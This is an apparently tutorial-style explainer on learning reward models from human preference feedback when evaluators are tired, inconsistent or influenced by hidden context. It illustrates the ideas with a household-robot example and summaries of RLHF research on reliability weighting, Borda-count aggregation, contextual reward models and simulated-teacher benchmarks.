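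Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating reliability does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose Ana mistakenly picks a clip worth 2 points less than the other. With a reliability factor of 0.5, that choice has a probability of 27% under the true reward. With a factor of 2, the probability is 1.8%, about 15 times lower, so the same mistake counts much more heavily against the true reward. When in doubt, it is safer to assume that evaluators are less reliable than they seem.

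### Where reliability weights go wrong

Some methods use a weaker correction, which leaves the choice formula unchanged and multiplies each answer's training penalty by a weight. If Ana judges the excellent clip only when she is tired, she still chooses it in 73% of those answers even if their weight is halved, so the fitted gap is still 1. Weighting helps only when better answers about the same or similar behaviour can outweigh the poor ones.

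*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses such weights for chatbot comparisons labelled by several people. The procedure estimates the true preference for each pair, measures how well each annotator matches those estimates, and repeats the two steps until the results settle. It then gives more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. With the MultiPref data, this weighting raised an eight-billion-parameter model's win rate on one automatic benchmark from 43.7% to 46.6%, but lowered a different model's from 78.2% to 77.1%.

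The weighting in this method is mild. Let $s$ be a pair's level of agreement, from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ a positive setting. The weight is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh(s/\lambda)+1\right)$$

which never falls below one half. A unanimous pair therefore counts at most twice as much as an evenly split one. Much of the effect probably comes from the estimation step, which classified 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under simple voting, and removed them from training. The lowest reliability scores mostly belonged to people with very few labels, so they are poor grounds for dismissing anyone. The method also assumes one true preference per pair. Huang and colleagues describe this as a statistical summary of differing views, but a summary can still hide a real disagreement.

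Hosseini and colleagues allow negative factors, so the system can reverse the answers of someone who consistently chooses the worse clip. To decide which answers are right, their method follows the majority. In simulations with three reliable experts and one who tended to choose the worse clip, it found the correct reward in all 200 runs. With one reliable expert and three unreliable ones, it found the reversed reward every time. If most evaluators miss a hidden flaw, such a method could therefore reverse a specialist's correct answers. Estimating a separate weight for every comparison doesn't avoid the problem, since *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also requires most comparisons to be reliable.

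Errors that depend on the behaviour being judged can also be hard to detect. If Ana misjudges only the clips in which the robot's arm hides a glass, her overall reliability may still look high. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested such errors on simulated robots and found that existing methods for removing noise had difficulty detecting them.

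### What happens when hidden context is averaged away

Using a reliability factor means assuming that people in different states want the same thing. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, examined what happens when preferences vary with hidden context. Hidden context is anything that affects the answers but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the evaluator's identity, the day of the week or the criterion she had in mind.

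They proved that ordinary Bradley–Terry training then ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule named after the 18th-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. An option's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the available options $\mathcal{A}$:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b)$$

This rule can overlook strong needs. Suppose that on four evenings out of five, Ana prefers having the robot vacuum after dinner to having it wait, by 1 point. On the fifth evening she has a migraine, and vacuuming is 10 points worse than waiting. If the app asks every evening, she chooses vacuuming 73% of the time on ordinary evenings and practically never with a migraine, or 58% overall. A pooled model learns to favor vacuuming, which leaves her an average of 1.2 points per evening worse off than waiting would. A model that also took her migraines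 as an input would leave her 0.8 points better off than waiting.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example about a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave out information that a minority badly needs.

The set of options being compared also affects which one ranks first. Suppose Ana prefers clip A to clip B on 60% of evenings, and B to A on the other 40%. With only these two clips, the pooled model ranks A first. If we add a near-copy of B that she always likes slightly less than B, she prefers both versions to A on her B evenings. A still wins 60% of its comparisons, but B now averages 70%, because it wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of those with its copy. The pooled model therefore ranks B first. *AllotNet* (2026), a study of moral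 judgements about humanitarian aid, cites this sensitivity to irrelevant alternatives as a reason to model context. For a robot, filling the query pool with variations on one behaviour can change which behaviour ranks first.

Averaging is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that the learned ranking matches the average reward if the hidden context adds independent errors with the same, reasonably regular distribution to every option. Tiredness that makes judgements of every clip equally noisy would fit. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) adds that pooled training ranks a pair correctly when every hidden context favours the same option. The reversal with Ana's three clips is consistent with this because her state depended on which pair she saw, whereas the Borda result assumes random pairs. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026)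 points out that the Borda result also assumes unlimited comparisons and a perfectly flexible reward model, so real training only approximates it.

Comparisons alone cannot always reveal the average reward, even in unlimited numbers. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) extends this result to choices with random noise and shows that two types of user are enough to cause the problem, unless the system knows something about who answered. Response times can supply some of the missing information under Echenique and colleagues' assumptions. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) points out that a split vote may reflect lasting differences between people, a forced choice between options that seemed equal, or both. A "same" button helps distinguish these causes.

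Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of values for each option in place of a single score. One version gives each option a mean $\mu$ and a spread $s$, and predicts

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. They tested it on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which people judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, and withheld the criterion from the model. The share of variation that the texts could explain was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The drop revealed that something was missing.

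A large spread can also serve as a warning. On prompts written to trick chatbots into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. Another version of the new method, which scored each answer by a pessimistic estimate from its range, preferred the harmful answer 13% of the time, though its accuracy on helpfulness was two percentage points lower than the ordinary model's. Without pessimistic scoring, that version preferred the harmful answer 32% of the time, so the improvement came from the pessimistic scoring.

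A cautious robot of this kind would never vacuum after dinner, which is better for Ana than vacuuming through her migraines but worse than detecting when she has one. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) also criticizes the method for averaging over the context separately for each option, which loses track of who gave the answers. The method could learn that Ana's reactions to vacuuming and to loud music both vary a lot, but not that she dislikes both on the same evenings.

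### Using recorded context or inferring it

If the log says which evenings Ana had a migraine, the reward model can take this as an input. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024) uses the form

$$R(A, x) = x^\top \Theta\, \phi(A)$$

where $x$ lists the features of the context, $\phi(A)$ lists the features of the behaviour, and $\Theta$ is a table of weights for every combination of the two. If $x$ is always 1, this is the pooled model. If the context only multiplies every reward by the same factor, it is the reliability model.

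This flexibility requires more data. With 100 behaviour features, a pooled model needs 100 weights, while a model with five context features needs 500. Assuming that the contexts differ along only two underlying dimensions cuts this to about 200. *AllotNet* instead learns a few sets of weights and mixes them according to the recorded context, which makes it easier to see which behaviours each set rewards. Its validation used a synthetic population with known preferences, so it shows that the method can recover such differences in preferences but not that real people differ in that way.

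Some conditions that affect feedback are not logged. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) infers a hidden variable from several answers by the same person and uses it as an input to the reward model. After Ana has rejected two noisy clips this evening, the system could expect her to reject a third, but it would draw the same conclusion if she had pressed the left button twice without looking. If it combines answers from several evenings, it may also average over her states and treat her as having a slight headache every day.

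Sun and colleagues proved that when their simplified model is given only a new person's choices, it can keep making errors about that person no matter how many examples it receives. Asking a few direct questions, such as "Do you want quiet tonight?", may help more than inferring many answers.

### States that change while someone watches

The methods above treat the evaluator's state as fixed during a clip. Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, allow it to change at every step. In their main example, a person reads a chatbot's answer as it appears. At step $h$, the visible situation $s_h$ is the text so far and the action $a_h$ is the next piece of text. The hidden state $u_h$ could be the reader's amusement, her frustration or her confidence that the answer is going somewhere. The model has three parts:

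$$u_h \sim w_h(\text{history}, s_h, a_h), \qquad r_h = r_h(s_h, u_h, a_h), \qquad o_h \sim e_h(r_h)$$

The history and the latest step produce the hidden state, which helps determine the reward $r_h$. The reward produces the feedback $o_h$, such as a thumbs-up. The system observes the text and the feedback but never the hidden state or the reward.

The same step can please or annoy someone depending on what came before. Once Ana has seen a glass wobble, she may watch the rest of the clip nervously and dislike an ordinary reach towards the next glass. A reward model that scores each step separately cannot represent this effect.

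Kausik and colleagues prove that a policy's expected reward stays the same if one replaces the hidden states with their probabilities given the visible history. The system therefore needs to learn only how people tend to react after each visible history, without recovering each feeling. Treating every history as a separate situation would be impractical, because with ten possible combinations of situation and action at each step, there are $10^{20}$ histories of 20 steps. Their algorithms learn how the visible situation changes from one step to the next, which avoids this growth in that part of the problem.

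They also allow feedback at several points in an episode, and illustrate its value with a combination lock. A lock with four ten-digit dials may take 10,000 attempts to open if it gives a signal only when it opens. If it clicks after each correct digit, 40 are enough, or several times that if the clicks are sometimes too faint to hear. The robot likewise learns more from a thumbs-down at the moment the glass rocks than from a low rating for the whole evening. The theory leaves out the attention such feedback takes, which matters to someone who is already tired.

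The guarantees concern regret, the total reward lost by not using the best policy from the start. Regret over $T$ episodes grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, so running 100 times as many episodes cuts the average loss per episode to a tenth. This requires that the next visible situation depend only on the current one and the action, though the hidden states may depend on the whole history. The possible reward functions must also be limited in complexity, and the average feedback must be a fixed function of the reward. Kausik and colleagues show that the obvious conversion from ratings to comparisons fails, and they provide another.

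Each episode also starts with a new history, and the rule that produces hidden states stays the same. The theory therefore does not cover fatigue that builds up over sixty clips unless the project treats the entire session as one episode.

### Simulated teachers as a stress test

Researchers often compare training methods using simulated evaluators, since these are cheap and their true reward is known. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a standard set of simulated evaluators for robot tasks, each of which differs from a perfect evaluator in one way.

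| Teacher | Behaviour | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | Chooses at random according to the Bradley–Terry formula | Reliability factor of 1 |
| Mistaken | Reverses some of its answers | 10% of answers |
| Short-sighted | Gives more weight to the end of a clip | Weight falls by 10% with each step back from the end |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if both clips are poor | Minimum total reward |
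| Equal | Calls similar clips equally good | Minimum difference in reward |

The short-sighted teacher resembles Ana when she skips to the end of a clip. If the glass rocks 30 steps before the clip finishes, this teacher gives that moment only 4% of the weight it gives the last step.

The two training methods that Lee and colleagues tested often did badly with the stochastic and mistaken teachers, whose answers could be wrong. On a difficult walking task, teachers that could skip a comparison or call it a tie led to better results than the perfect teacher, which always had to pick a winner.

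A training method that fails with these teachers is unlikely to work with people, but passing is only weak evidence that it will. Each teacher's fault also stays the same throughout, so the standard test doesn't measure how well a method handles changing states. A team could adapt the test by lowering the reliability factor from 2 to 0.5 over 200 queries while making the teacher gradually more short-sighted. Running the adapted test once with random pairs and once with clips that improve over time would show which treatments can distinguish the effects of fatigue from those of reward.

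*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) compared scripted teachers with real people. Its reward model considers the earlier steps of a clip and learns which moments matter most. In maze tasks with human answers, agents trained with this model scored 49 on average, compared with 20 for a conventional reward model and 59 for the task's true reward. On some easier tasks, the conventional methods did better with scripted answers than with human ones, so testing with scripts alone would have overstated how well they work with people.

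Human and scripted feedback also differed often on every task. In one example, the person noticed which way the simulated robot was heading, while the script only added up rewards. The script made no random errors, so adding some would not have reproduced the difference. The people giving feedback were the researchers themselves, who knew the tasks well. Ordinary evaluators' feedback might differ from the script's even more, or for other reasons.

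Kim and colleagues called for a new benchmark, and recent datasets with real people partly meet that need, mostly for text. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compares two ways of judging legal writing. Comparing texts worked better than scoring them with detailed guides, and took a median of 1.9 minutes instead of 4.7. In 300 further comparisons, the researchers reversed which text in each pair was longer and showed the pairs to returning annotators, which directly tested one interface condition. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* collected 821 usable judgements from 87 people, but tested models only on the "much better" choices because people repeated the weaker ones less consistently. This makes the test cleaner but removes the answers that the evaluator's state probably affects most. None of these datasets has the same people judge the same robot clips both fresh and tired, and a public benchmark that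 did so would fill the gap.

### Which differences to keep

Tiredness during judging is usually a nuisance, because Ana doesn't want her robot to handle crystal less carefully just because she was tired when she rated it. A migraine changes what she needs. The two can go into one formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta(n)\,[R(A,c)-R(B,c)]\big)$$

Here $n$ stands for conditions that only affect how well she judges, such as her position in the session, and $c$ stands for conditions that change what she wants. After training, the project drops $\beta(n)$ and keeps $R$. The robot supplies the current value of $c$.

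The same condition can affect both how a person gives feedback and what they want from the robot. Ana may be tired while judging clips, and she may also want the robot to be quiet on evenings when she is tired. The log therefore needs to record how she felt when she answered and which situation the question was about. The app can also ask her on a rested morning what the robot should do on exhausting days. If her reply matches what she says on those days, she probably does need the robot to behave differently then. If it doesn't, either answer could be wrong, and the app should ask again before the robot changes its behaviour.

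Lower reliability moves all choice probabilities towards 50%, whereas a new need reverses some choices and leaves others unchanged, so the pattern of answers also helps distinguish them. A migraine, for example, reverses Ana's choice about vacuuming but not her choice about the crystal. Shortcuts can cause reversals too, as when she skipped to the end of each clip and chose the riskier one. A reversal should therefore count as evidence of a new need only if she still catches known flaws in that state.

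Whether a reward model should reflect mood also depends on whether the evaluator is the person the system serves. Paid evaluators might prefer sympathetic chatbot answers because their other work has upset them, and that preference shouldn't shape the chatbot for everyone. But if Ana is upset and wants her own robot to speak more gently that evening, the robot should adapt.

The robot also has to know her state when it acts. A "quiet tonight" button is more reliable and less intrusive than guessing from her behaviour. If she hasn't pressed it, the robot can still weigh the risk. If vacuuming gains 1 point on an ordinary evening and loses 10 when she has a migraine, it is worthwhile only when the chance of a migraine is below one in eleven.
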